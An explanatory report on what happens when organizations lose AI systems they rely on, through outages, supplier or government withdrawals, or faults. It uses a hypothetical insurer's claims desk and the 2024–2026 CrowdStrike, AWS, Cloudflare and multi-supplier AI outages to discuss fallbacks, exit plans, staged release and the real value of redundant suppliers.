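# What happens when an organization suddenly loses an AI system it relies on

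## How organizations come to rely on AI systems, and the ways they lose them

Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that offices now use run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text to read, write and, increasingly, operate other software. Most organizations rent these models over the internet from a small number of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rather than build their own. They use them for everyday tasks such as drafting letters, sorting applications, writing code and answering customers.

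An organization can lose a rented AI system within minutes. The supplier's computers may fail, the supplier may retire or pause the model, a government may forbid it, or the organization may turn it off after discovering that it has been making mistakes. The harm depends partly on the cause and partly on what the organization set up beforehand.

### An AI system at a claims desk

At a hypothetical insurer, 30 handlers on the motor claims desk deal with 600 new claims a day. The desk now uses AI in three parts of its work.

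The most visible kind of AI system is a tool that staff use directly. For example, an insurance claims handler pastes a garage's report into a chat window, asks for a summary or a draft letter, then corrects the result and sends it. If the tool stops working, the handler writes the letter without it, more slowly.

The desk also uses a model as a component of other software. The claims program sends each incoming form and its photographs to the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed channel through which one program sends requests to another. The model returns a label: repair, write-off, or refer to the fraud team. No one watches this exchange, and some handlers may not know that a model is involved. When the model stops responding, claims pile up without labels, and the problem looks like a fault in the claims program.

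An agent is a system that takes a goal and carries out the steps itself. When handling an insurance claim, for example, it might notice that the police report is missing, email the policyholder for it, check the reply against the policy, book a repair and update the record. An agent that stops halfway can leave repairs that nobody recorded and policyholders waiting for a response after replying to an email that no employee wrote. Staff then have to go through the files to work out what the agent had already done.

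The insurer does not let its agent pay anyone, and real financial firms are about as cautious. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, two British financial regulators, surveyed 196 firms in 2026, of which 105 answered detailed questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 used agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents start payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes within a year.

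The mixture of bought and home-made systems is also realistic. EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. When presenting the results, EIOPA (2026) noted that insurers rely heavily on outside providers. According to the law firm DLA Piper, insurers buy standard products for general office needs, but for core processes they use their own applications built on third-party or open-source models.

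### The layers underneath

When a handler presses the button for a summary, the request passes through several companies' equipment. It travels over the insurer's internet line and often through a company that directs web traffic and filters out attacks. It then reaches the application, here the claims program, which runs on its maker's servers. The application checks the handler's login, fetches the policy and earlier letters, adds standing instructions and sends everything to the model supplier. The supplier runs the model on specialized chips, which often belong to a cloud company that rents out computing power. The answer returns by the same route.

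Virtualization Review's *Cloud Resilience Expert*, an account of a 2026 talk by the infrastructure analyst Greg Schulz, gives a longer list of parts whose failure can disable an assistant, including login services, credentials and internal knowledge stores. Restoring the chat window does not help while the model or the login service behind it is still down.

Each added layer increases the total downtime. Suppose that each of the four layers (network, application, model supplier, cloud) works 99.9% of the time, or all but about nine hours a year, and that they fail independently. The request needs all four, so it gets through 0.999⁴, or 99.6%, of the time. The desk therefore loses about 35 hours a year, even though each company can truthfully advertise only nine hours of downtime.

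The obvious remedy is a second chain through a different model supplier. If the two chains are independent, both will be down together for only about eight minutes a year. But if both suppliers rent from the same cloud company, all nine hours of that company's downtime will disable both chains, and most of the benefit of the second contract is lost. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several systems that people had thought independent. Leach (2026), chief strategy officer of an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, warned in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* that firms which have diversified on paper may still depend on the same model, cloud or connecting software. According to DIGIT, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in the British survey.

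An insurer may have trouble finding out whether its two chains share a supplier. In the same survey, 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed internally (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). For third-party systems, about 81% relied instead on the vendor's assurances and the contract.

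### How many organizations use AI, and how heavily

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks on whether they have recently used AI in any business function. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 25.0% of businesses with employees said yes for the period ending November 1, 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier. The comparison is slightly rough because an executive order led the bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its October question, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Use is much higher among large firms. Willison calculated an average of about 41% for firms with 250 or more employees over the six surveys to early October.

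Businesses can use AI without relying on it. The United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, nearly three times the share in late 2023. Only 10% of those users described their use as extensive. Use was similarly limited in the United States, where *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions. The U.S. responses date from November 2025 to January 2026, so they probably understate present use.

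Employees may also use AI tools that management doesn't know about, and managers can't plan for the loss of those tools. ONS found that 55% of workers use AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses use it. Part of the gap exists because large firms employ more people and adopt AI more often, and because the figure for workers includes study. But ONS also pointed to employees who start using tools independently.

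None of these surveys measures dependence, which is how much of its work an organization would lose or do worse without the system, given its alternatives. If a claims handler clears 20 claims a day with AI and 12 without, 30 handlers clear 600 with it and 360 without it, so their desk depends on AI for 40% of its output. If the insurer had kept the 50 handlers it needed before AI, they could clear all 600 unaided, and the insurer would hardly depend on the software even if they used it just as much. In Virtualization Review's report, Schulz said that if a firm relies on AI enough to cut staff, the AI is a single point of failure. The handlers who stay may also become less able to work without it.

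The economy-wide averages are only partly reassuring, because a firm that uses AI in one function can still come to a halt if all its other work depends on that function. Wraight reported that in British finance, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material in 2026, up from 35% in 2024.

### Four ways of losing a system

An outage is an unplanned loss of service that the supplier is trying to repair. A withdrawal is a deliberate decision to stop offering or using a system that still runs. That decision can come from the supplier, a government, or a user who has found a fault. The table shows the usual pattern for each.

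| | Warning | Likely duration | Substitute allowed? | May the old system go back on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | Minutes to hours, rarely days | Yes | Yes, once the supplier repairs it |
| Withdrawal by the supplier | Often months for a retirement, little or none for a safety pause | Permanent for a retirement, open-ended for a pause | Yes | Only if the supplier decides to restore it |
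| Withdrawal on a government's order | Anything from hours to months | Until the order expires or someone lifts it | Depends on how far the order reaches | Not before the order permits it |
| Withdrawal by the user after a fault | The user picks the moment | Until a repair passes the user's tests | Yes, if it does not share the fault | Yes, at the user's own risk |

In an outage everyone wants service restored, and waiting is often sensible. But at ten in the morning the people on the desk do not know whether service will return at eleven or the next day, and moving 30 people to another way of working is itself disruptive.

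A supplier that retires an old model normally gives notice. A phase-out is a retirement spread over a set period so that users have time to move. A supplier that pauses a model because it has behaved dangerously can't give users that time. For the first hour, a pause looks like an outage to users, but no engineer is working to bring the same model back unchanged.

A government order can take a working AI system away from users who have done nothing wrong. The 2026 order against Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, led to a 19-day suspension. What users can do next depends on the order's wording. An order that names one model leaves the supplier's other models available, but if it names the supplier, an insurer, for example, has to find every product that contains that supplier's models, including claims software it bought from another company.

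When the user finds the fault, the system's earlier output may also be wrong. Suppose the labeling model has been marking flood-damaged cars as repairable for three weeks. At 600 claims a day over 15 working days, the desk has 9,000 labels to search, on top of losing the model. Leach calls this kind of failure silent, because a monitor that checks only whether a system is running will not detect it. Turning the system off can also be difficult. Several corporate security chiefs told Leach that tests of their kill switches had found AI services that did not stop at once and had to be isolated in a series of steps. The faulty model also remains available after it is turned off, and as the queue grows, someone at the insurer will be tempted to turn it back on with the fault unfixed.

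### Fallbacks, exit plans and tolerances

A fallback is the way a task gets done when the AI system is unavailable. It can be another model, older software, or people with forms and telephones. Engineers call it failover when a program switches requests to the substitute automatically. A written fallback plan is of little use if nobody has practiced it, and Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, recommended that organizations rehearse high-impact work with the AI tool unavailable. They noted that the procedure has to work when time is short and the person best able to help is busy.

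An impact tolerance is the longest disruption of a service that an organization, or its regulator, has decided is acceptable. The claims desk can calculate its own from its backlog, which grows by 240 claims a day without AI. After three days, 720 claims are waiting, which is two days' work at the slower pace. If the insurer has decided that no policyholder should wait more than two working days for a first response, its tolerance for losing the AI is three working days. The 720 claims stay in the queue after the AI returns until somebody works overtime, because thirty handlers with AI clear exactly the 600 claims that arrive each day.

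A fallback keeps the desk running through a short outage. If the supplier is not coming back, or the insurer no longer wants to use it, the insurer needs an exit plan, which is a written and tested plan for leaving a supplier without stopping an important service. The plan has to cover who exports the data, which system comes next and how long that system will take to install and check. If that takes 30 working days and the handlers work without an AI system in the meantime, the backlog reaches 7,200 claims, far beyond the tolerance. An exit plan therefore needs a fallback that can last until the new system is ready.

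### Why a substitute model is not a spare part

Failover can send a request to another supplier's model in seconds. Everything that the desk built around the old model stays where it was.

Prompts are the standing instructions sent with every request. After a year the desk's prompts run to four pages, and many lines correct the tendencies of one model. One line forbids apologies, because early drafts contained so many that they read like admissions of liability. Another model might not have needed that line, or might follow it so strictly that letters to injured people sound cold. Small differences in output can also cause errors in other software. If the substitute returns "total loss" where the claims program accepts only "write-off", the program rejects the label.

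The test results also apply only to the old model. Before launch, the desk ran that model on 2,000 past claims with known outcomes and adjusted its instructions until it referred about 8% of claims to the fraud team, or 48 a day. With the same instructions, a new model might refer 20%, or 120 a day, when the team can examine perhaps 60. Leach argues that a customer should treat any change in a model's behavior as a change to its own production systems, with new evaluation and monitoring and, for high-impact uses, formal approval. By that standard, a fallback model is ready only if someone has validated it beforehand.

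Permissions do not transfer automatically to a replacement system. The insurer's security staff reviewed the old agent before giving it credentials to read files and book garages, and the contract with its supplier covers the handling of medical reports. A new supplier has neither the credentials nor the contract, so sending it injury claims on the afternoon of an outage could put the insurer in breach of data protection law, even if the new model works well.

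Finally, there is stored context: past conversations, saved notes, and the index that lets the assistant search old files. Many such indexes store each document as a long list of numbers computed by one model. A different model generally can't use those numbers, so the insurer must process its archive again. Notes are harder to replace because they may exist nowhere else. Virtualization Review recommends keeping recovery instructions, contact lists and similar knowledge outside the AI service. An insurer that kept its only record of which garages overcharge in the assistant's memory would be unable to reach it once the login stopped working.

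## The CrowdStrike, Amazon and Cloudflare failures of 2024 and 2025

Some of the most detailed records of organizations suddenly losing a system come from ordinary computing. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, crashed Windows computers around the world. In October 2025 part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, failed for more than half a day. Four weeks later Cloudflare, which directs and filters web traffic, failed for several hours. The AWS failure cut users off from ChatGPT, and the Cloudflare failure cut them off from both ChatGPT and Claude, although none of the three failures began in a large language model.

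All three companies published detailed reports, which give the following times.

| | Time until the company reversed the fault | Further time until recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024 | 78 minutes | About 11 days, for 99% of machines |
| AWS, October 20, 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | About 12 hours, longer for some databases |
| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 2 hours 36 minutes |

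CrowdStrike reversed its fault fastest, but its customers took by far the longest to recover. Recovery times differed because of the damage each fault had done before engineers removed it.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, and loads early in startup so that it is in place before any malicious software runs. A serious error in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

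CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Small data files with rules for spotting new attack techniques went to all customers at once.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of Falcon introduced a type of rule with 21 fields but mistakenly supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mistake did no harm for almost five months because every rule had a wildcard in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The company's automated tests used the same wildcard, so they didn't reveal the mistake.

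At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which set a specific condition in field 21. The program that checks rules before release also expected 21 values, so it approved the rule. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, read memory outside the list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike replaced the file at 05:27. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organizations running critical services. Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes were not affected, nor were Macs and Linux machines.

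Many computers could not download the corrected file because they loaded the bad one and crashed first. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart them on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi, so that the download might finish before the next crash. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the bad file by hand. Machines with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key. For some cloud servers, administrators had to detach the virtual disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file there and move the disk back.

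These steps are simple but take a long time across a large organization. If each repair takes 15 minutes, 50 technicians need 50 working hours to fix 10,000 computers. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on July 22, and more than 97% of Falcon installations were back online by July 24. Meanwhile, criminals circulated a fake recovery manual that installed malicious software.

### Delta's slow recovery

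Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights, far more than any other US airline, and its disruption lasted well into the following week, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The Australian outlet 2LT reported that the cancellations and delays affected 1.4 million passengers and that other airlines recovered more quickly. But GeekWire reported that United was still warning customers about delays on Saturday, the day after the update.

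Delta sued CrowdStrike that October. It argued that CrowdStrike had released the update with almost no testing and no staged rollout, and had installed it on Delta's computers without the airline's knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed the length of the disruption on Delta, which they said had outdated systems and had refused offers of help.

These accounts mostly explain different things. Delta's explains why its computers crashed, and CrowdStrike partly supported it by conceding in its own analysis that it should release such rules in stages. But the other airlines received the same file, so the file alone cannot explain why Delta took longer to recover. Something about Delta must also have slowed its recovery, whether the age of its systems, the number and importance of the machines that crashed, or the way it organized repairs. CrowdStrike and Microsoft had an interest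 in blaming the age of the systems.

The US Transportation Department classified Delta's disruption as "controllable" by the airline, according to the AutismIT Wiki article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*. US authorities have since ended their investigation of Delta, iTnews reported in *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed much of Delta's suit to proceed, including its claim of gross negligence (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). The judge dismissed the fraud and product liability claims. Georgia courts can dismiss a claim at that stage only if it is certain to fail, so the ruling is little evidence of who was right (Transportation Today, *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*). Delta puts its losses at $550 million, partly offset by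 $50 million saved on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be limited to a few million dollars, which would leave Delta bearing nearly all of the cost even if it wins.

### Amazon's empty address record

The AWS failure began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program writes lists of DynamoDB's current addresses, and three copies of a second program, in separate groups of data centers, publish them to DNS. AWS runs three copies so that losing one will not stop the updates.

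On the night of October 19, one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked that its list was newer than the published one, but by the time it reached the DynamoDB entry for Northern Virginia, another copy had published a much newer list. The slow copy overwrote that list with its older one. The faster copy then carried out its routine deletion of old lists, including the one that had just gone live. This emptied the entry and left the records in a state that none of the three copies could repair.

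Each copy could run without the others, but they all wrote to the same record. This was a common-mode failure in a system that AWS had designed for redundancy.

Connections began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes, but some of their repair tools also needed DynamoDB, and they did not get those tools working again until 1:15 a.m. They restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m.

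By that time EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, had developed a separate problem. Its management software holds a lease on each physical server and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. Many of those leases had expired during the two and a half hours DynamoDB was down. When the database came back, the software tried to renew so many of them that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming requests and restart the management machines, and by 5:28 they had cleared the backlog.

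Customers could then start new servers again, but many had no working network connection until a second backlog cleared at 10:36. Meanwhile, automatic health checks marked servers as failed because their connections were not ready, which took usable capacity out of service. Engineers switched off this automatic failover at 9:36. Most services were normal by 2:20 p.m., though AWS did not finish repairing some data warehouses until 4:05 the next morning.

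The AWS outage cut off users of ChatGPT, the AI search service Perplexity and Amazon's assistant Alexa+, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). Companies that ran call centers on Amazon Connect also had trouble for much of the day. Their callers got busy tones or silence, and some staff could not sign in.

Claude's website also failed that day, for about eight minutes. Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) attributes this to the company's own faulty deployment, so failures on the same day do not necessarily mean that two services share a weak point.

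### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare checks whether each visitor to a website is a person or a program. A machine-learning model scores every request, using a list of about 60 characteristics that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes and sends to its whole network.

At 11:05 UTC on November 18, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces this list. The change was sensible, but the query that built the list did not specify which part of the database to read, so it now found a second set of the same tables and returned duplicates. The list grew past 200 entries, the most that Cloudflare's traffic software could accept, and the software crashed because its programmers had not provided for a longer one. According to Cloudflare (2025), serious failures began at 11:20.

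Engineers first suspected an attack. Only part of the database had received the change, so every five minutes the system might produce a good list or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page, which another company hosts, also went down. The engineers did not concentrate on restoring an old list until 13:37. They had a good one in place worldwide at 14:30, and everything was normal by 17:06.

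ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, recorded error codes that indicated a fault in Cloudflare's servers rather than in network connections. Customers can use this kind of monitoring to see which layer has failed before the supplier has identified the cause.

Many of Cloudflare's customers could not change their settings during the outage. The login page for Cloudflare's control panel used one of the tools that had failed, so customers could get in only if they were already signed in or had programs with separate credentials. After the main repair, so many customers tried to log in at once that they overloaded the page for most of another hour.

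Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software. It did not crash, but it gave every visitor a score of zero, which marked them all as likely bots. Websites that blocked bots therefore turned away real people, although the software reported no errors.

SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) listed both AI services among those affected, but the models themselves kept running. OpenAI said its websites failed for about three hours, while its mobile apps and API worked normally. *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), IsDown's copy of Anthropic's status notes, lists only the claude.ai website as affected, also for about three hours, and attributes the outage to an outside vendor.

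At the insurer's claims desk, a handler who used ChatGPT in a browser and kept a Claude subscription as a fallback would have lost both, because the two rival companies' websites depended on Cloudflare. The claims program could have kept labeling claims through the API, provided that no other part of it relied on Cloudflare. Claude.ai went down again for about half an hour on December 5, the day of a second, shorter Cloudflare failure. According to Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025), an upstream provider fixed the problem.

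### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a few users first and checks the results before giving it to more. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how this worked for its software. Before a release, the team responsible writes down what counts as success or failure, how quickly to expand, and what to do if something goes wrong. The new version goes to Cloudflare's employees, then to customers on free plans, then to a growing share of everyone else. If errors rise at any stage, the system restores the previous version automatically.

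Releasing the update in stages would have helped CrowdStrike greatly, because its faulty rule crashed computers almost immediately. If the company had first sent the rule to 1% of the 8.5 million machines it eventually crashed, and then paused, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

Before their failures, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare released software in stages but exempted data files. They wanted to respond to attackers within minutes, and a data file can seem less risky than a new program. Staging leaves the customers who get an update last exposed to a new attack for longer. Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needed to make changes almost instantly, and by May 2026 it had extended staged release to the settings and data files that its traffic systems use. CrowdStrike added stages for its rules and let customers decide when to install them.

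Rollback means putting back the last version that worked. A company can do this quickly only if it has kept that version and has a way to install it. AWS's software had deleted the active address list, so engineers had to intervene. Cloudflare had an old list, but getting it in place worldwide took 53 minutes from the decision to focus on restoring it. Cloudflare's servers now reject a list they cannot read and keep using the previous one. If there is no previous list, they let traffic through without a reliable bot score, which is usually better for a website than being unreachable.

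Even a perfect rollback removes only the cause of an outage. Crashed laptops still have to be restarted and expired leases renewed, and those jobs took up most of the recovery time at CrowdStrike and AWS.

### Repair tools and spare capacity

AWS's customer support site switched to a backup in another region as planned. But a system that looked up account details was returning incorrect results, so the site turned away legitimate customers for almost three hours. AWS had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for it to return incorrect results.

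Cloudflare's staff had a similar problem because they protect their internal tools with Cloudflare's own security products. When those products failed, some engineers could not reach the tools they needed for the repair. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services, and on April 7, 2026, it held a drill with more than 200 staff. The drill matters because an untested emergency login may depend on the system that is down.

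AI can introduce a new dependence of this kind. In TechInformed, Tim Flower of the software company Nexthink argues that firms have replaced much of their troubleshooting skill with AI tools that can fail in the same outage. Nexthink sells monitoring software, and the article offers no measurements, so it is weak evidence that this is common. But Cloudflare now uses AI agents to review code and help analyze incidents. If a company's incident tools depend on a model reached through its own network, a failure of that network will disable the tools when engineers need them.

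Spare capacity is most reliable when it is already running. Throughout the AWS failure, servers that customers had started beforehand stayed healthy, but a company that planned to start extra servers in an emergency could not count on doing so until mid-morning. Customers who kept live copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could also keep using them, though the copies fell behind on changes made in Virginia.

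The spare also has to be big enough to carry the full load. Suppose a service needs 15 servers at its busiest and runs 10 in each of two locations. If one location fails, the other has only two-thirds of the capacity the service needs. Full coverage would take 15 servers in each location, or 30 in total. When the faulty health checks removed whole locations from service at AWS, some of the customers' remaining servers could not carry the load.

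### Which lessons apply to AI models

Staged release works for AI models too, but a model that makes worse decisions is harder to spot than a crashed computer because it still returns answers on time. Cloudflare's older software similarly went on issuing scores of zero.

The claims desk could test a new model on 5% of its claims, or 30 a day. The old model refers about 8% of claims to the fraud team, which would be two or three of those 30. If the new model refers 20%, it will send about six. That difference could be chance on the first day, but after five days the new model would have referred about 30 claims instead of the expected 12, and someone should stop the rollout.

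Sending the same 5% of claims to a second supplier's model can keep a backup ready. A model that handles 30 real claims every day already has credentials, a contract and tested instructions, though the insurer would still have to arrange enough capacity for the other 570. Failures at AI suppliers can also overlap, as when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed on the same day.

Rollback is less useful to an organization that rents its model, because only the supplier can restore the old version. If the supplier removed that version because it behaved dangerously, restoring it would bring back the danger. Rollback also cannot undo repairs that an agent has already booked by mistake.

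Keeping copies in several regions does not protect against the withdrawal of a model. Customers of Amazon's DynamoDB with copies in other regions could use them because only the Virginia region had failed. When a supplier or a government withdraws a model, the decision normally covers every copy.

The biggest difference is that waiting may not solve the problem when an AI model is withdrawn. When DynamoDB came back on October 20, customers reconnected to the same service and did not have to rewrite or retest anything. A withdrawn AI model may come back changed or not at all, so each day the insurer delays starting on a replacement may add a day that its handlers must work without AI.

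## When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed on the same day

On the morning of Thursday, September 3, 2026, US time, three of the most widely used AI services failed within about 80 minutes of one another: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Grok, from SpaceX's AI division (also called xAI or SpaceXAI). Some organizations that had signed up with two suppliers to avoid depending on one could therefore have lost both.

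The times below are in UTC, four hours ahead of New York. They come from the suppliers' status notices and from statements to WIRED.

| | Trouble began | Partial recovery | Over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 15:25, most models normal | 16:16 |
| Grok | 13:30 | None announced | 17:05 |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, fix in place according to OpenAI | 16:55 |

Claude Sonnet 5 had already returned errors from 12:37 to 12:56 that day, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Half an hour later the larger models began to fail. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status log, lists seven: Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 recovered last, so a firm that used one as a fallback for the other had neither for almost three hours. Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, seemed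 unaffected when Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down* (2026) was published.

Grok failed on the web, in its phone apps and inside the social network X. xAI's US programming interface also failed, but its European one kept working, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok simultaneously hit by major outages*.

OpenAI told WIRED that a routing error had made ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, unavailable to some users. The company said it fixed the error at about 15:17, but its status log, copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), doesn't mention a fix until 15:50. The notice listed ChatGPT and Codex but not OpenAI's API, so a program that switched from Claude's API to OpenAI's may have fared better than a person who switched from Claude to ChatGPT.

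Reports disagree about whether Google's Gemini also failed. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, reported that Gemini was down from 14:45 to 15:15, based on users' experience. But Google announced no outage, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no Gemini incident in Google's service history. Downdetector, which collects user complaints, received about 500 about Gemini, compared with a peak of more than 35,000 about ChatGPT. The outage Monitor reported also began two minutes after ChatGPT's routing error, when many people would have been trying Gemini instead. Gemini may have slowed down briefly, but it probably did not fail as the others did.

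Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that the three confirmed outages overlapped for 93 minutes. Few users would have been without all three for that long, because most Claude models were back within 42 minutes of ChatGPT's failure.

### Looking for a common cause

Some reports quickly blamed Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reported a suspected Azure fault and reasoned that all three services use Azure and had failed at about the same time. That was a sensible guess, because a failure at Cloudflare had cut off ChatGPT and Claude together less than a year before.

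The records do not support the reports of a cloud outage. Notebookcheck found no incident in Azure's history for the region the reports had named. Amazon and Google reported no cloud outages either, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*).

A missing entry on a status page is weak evidence because suppliers write those pages themselves, but an incident six weeks earlier offers a useful comparison. On July 23, OpenAI (2026) blamed errors in ChatGPT and its API on failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, and Azure's status history has a report on its West US region for that date. In September, OpenAI described a routing error and mentioned no outside provider.

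A better candidate, at least for two of the three services, is a computing center in Memphis. SpaceXAI said an outage there had taken down Grok and apologized to its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic is one of SpaceXAI's compute partners. A SpaceX securities filing quoted by Willison (2026) shows that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in SpaceX's Colossus centers, which are in the Memphis area.

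Claude's main failure also began within minutes of Grok's. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, counted 39 days of serious disruption for Claude in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). If Claude's failures were unrelated to Grok's, and one began at a random time on each of those days, the chance of one starting within seven minutes of a given Grok outage would be about 1 in 240. The true chance is higher because failures cluster in busy hours, but it is still small.

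A link between the Claude and Grok outages is likely but unconfirmed. Anthropic cited only an "infrastructure issue" and named no outside company, though on August 28 it had openly blamed a cloud provider for another fault. Sonnet 5 failed almost an hour before Grok, and Claude recovered 49 minutes before Grok. The earlier recovery would make sense if Anthropic moved work to capacity it rents elsewhere, but Anthropic has not said that it did.

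ChatGPT failed more than an hour later. Some X users suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Something similar may have happened in June 2024, when Claude and Perplexity failed briefly on the morning of a ChatGPT outage that lasted nearly three hours. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes a wider infrastructure problem as possible then too.

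In 2026, any users who switched would have moved from the smaller services, Claude and Grok, to the largest, ChatGPT. Complaints on Downdetector peaked at about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. If complaints are even a rough guide to the number of users, all of Claude's and Grok's users together would have added less than a tenth to ChatGPT's load. A routing error can also overload a service without any new users. In July 2026, ChatGPT's website was unreachable for about 40 minutes because, OpenAI found, a mistaken configuration change had sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity.

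The timing of ChatGPT's outage doesn't need much explanation either. Notebookcheck counted 36 incidents logged by OpenAI in July and 19 in August. At those rates, the chance of one starting in any given three-hour period is about 7% to 14%, though most incidents are smaller than this one.

Nobody has established a common cause for all three failures. The public evidence best fits a fault in Memphis that took down Grok and probably part of Claude, followed by an unrelated mistake at OpenAI. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that suppliers explain too little for customers to judge how likely it is to happen again.

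### Earlier outages at AI suppliers

Single-supplier outages are much more common, and some have lasted longer. In June 2025 a routine operating system update on OpenAI's servers went wrong. According to OpenAI, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed at the peak, from 2 to 8 a.m. Pacific time on June 10, and full recovery took until 3 p.m. Engineers had to rebuild the affected machines, much as CrowdStrike's customers had to repair theirs.

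Claude Opus 4.6 had intermittent errors for about seven and a half hours on March 3, 2026, according to IsDown's *Outage in Claude* (2026). The errors affected both the chat website and the API, and returned after Anthropic's first fixes.

Such days seem to be becoming more frequent. Across Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, Ookla counted six days of serious disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later. Ookla defines such a day as one with more than ten times a service's own median number of user reports. A fast-growing service with few complaints on a normal day passes that threshold more easily than one that always gets many, which may partly explain why Claude had 39 of the 51 days and ChatGPT only two.

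The suppliers' own figures show a smaller gap. In early September, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's availability over the previous 90 days as 99.64% and Anthropic gave claude.ai's as 99.4%, which Notebookcheck converted to about eight and 13 hours of downtime. The difference was larger for the APIs that programs use. OpenAI's were available 99.94% of the time and Claude's 99.5%, or roughly one hour of downtime against 11. These are averages over many models and customers, so a firm that relies on one model may have much more or less downtime.

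### What a second supplier is worth

Suppose the insurer's claims desk has contracts with two suppliers, each available 99.5% of the time. Each is down for about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, which is 13 minutes.

Suppose some of each supplier's downtime comes from common-mode failures, which take all the suppliers down at once. That shared downtime counts in full, and only the rest is reduced by multiplying the suppliers' downtime rates together.

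| Share of each supplier's downtime that hits both | Time per year with neither |
|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |
| All | 44 hours |

With a 10% overlap, the second supplier still prevents about nine-tenths of the desk's downtime, so the contract may well be worth its price. But the remaining downtime is 21 times what the desk would expect if it assumed that the two suppliers fail independently.

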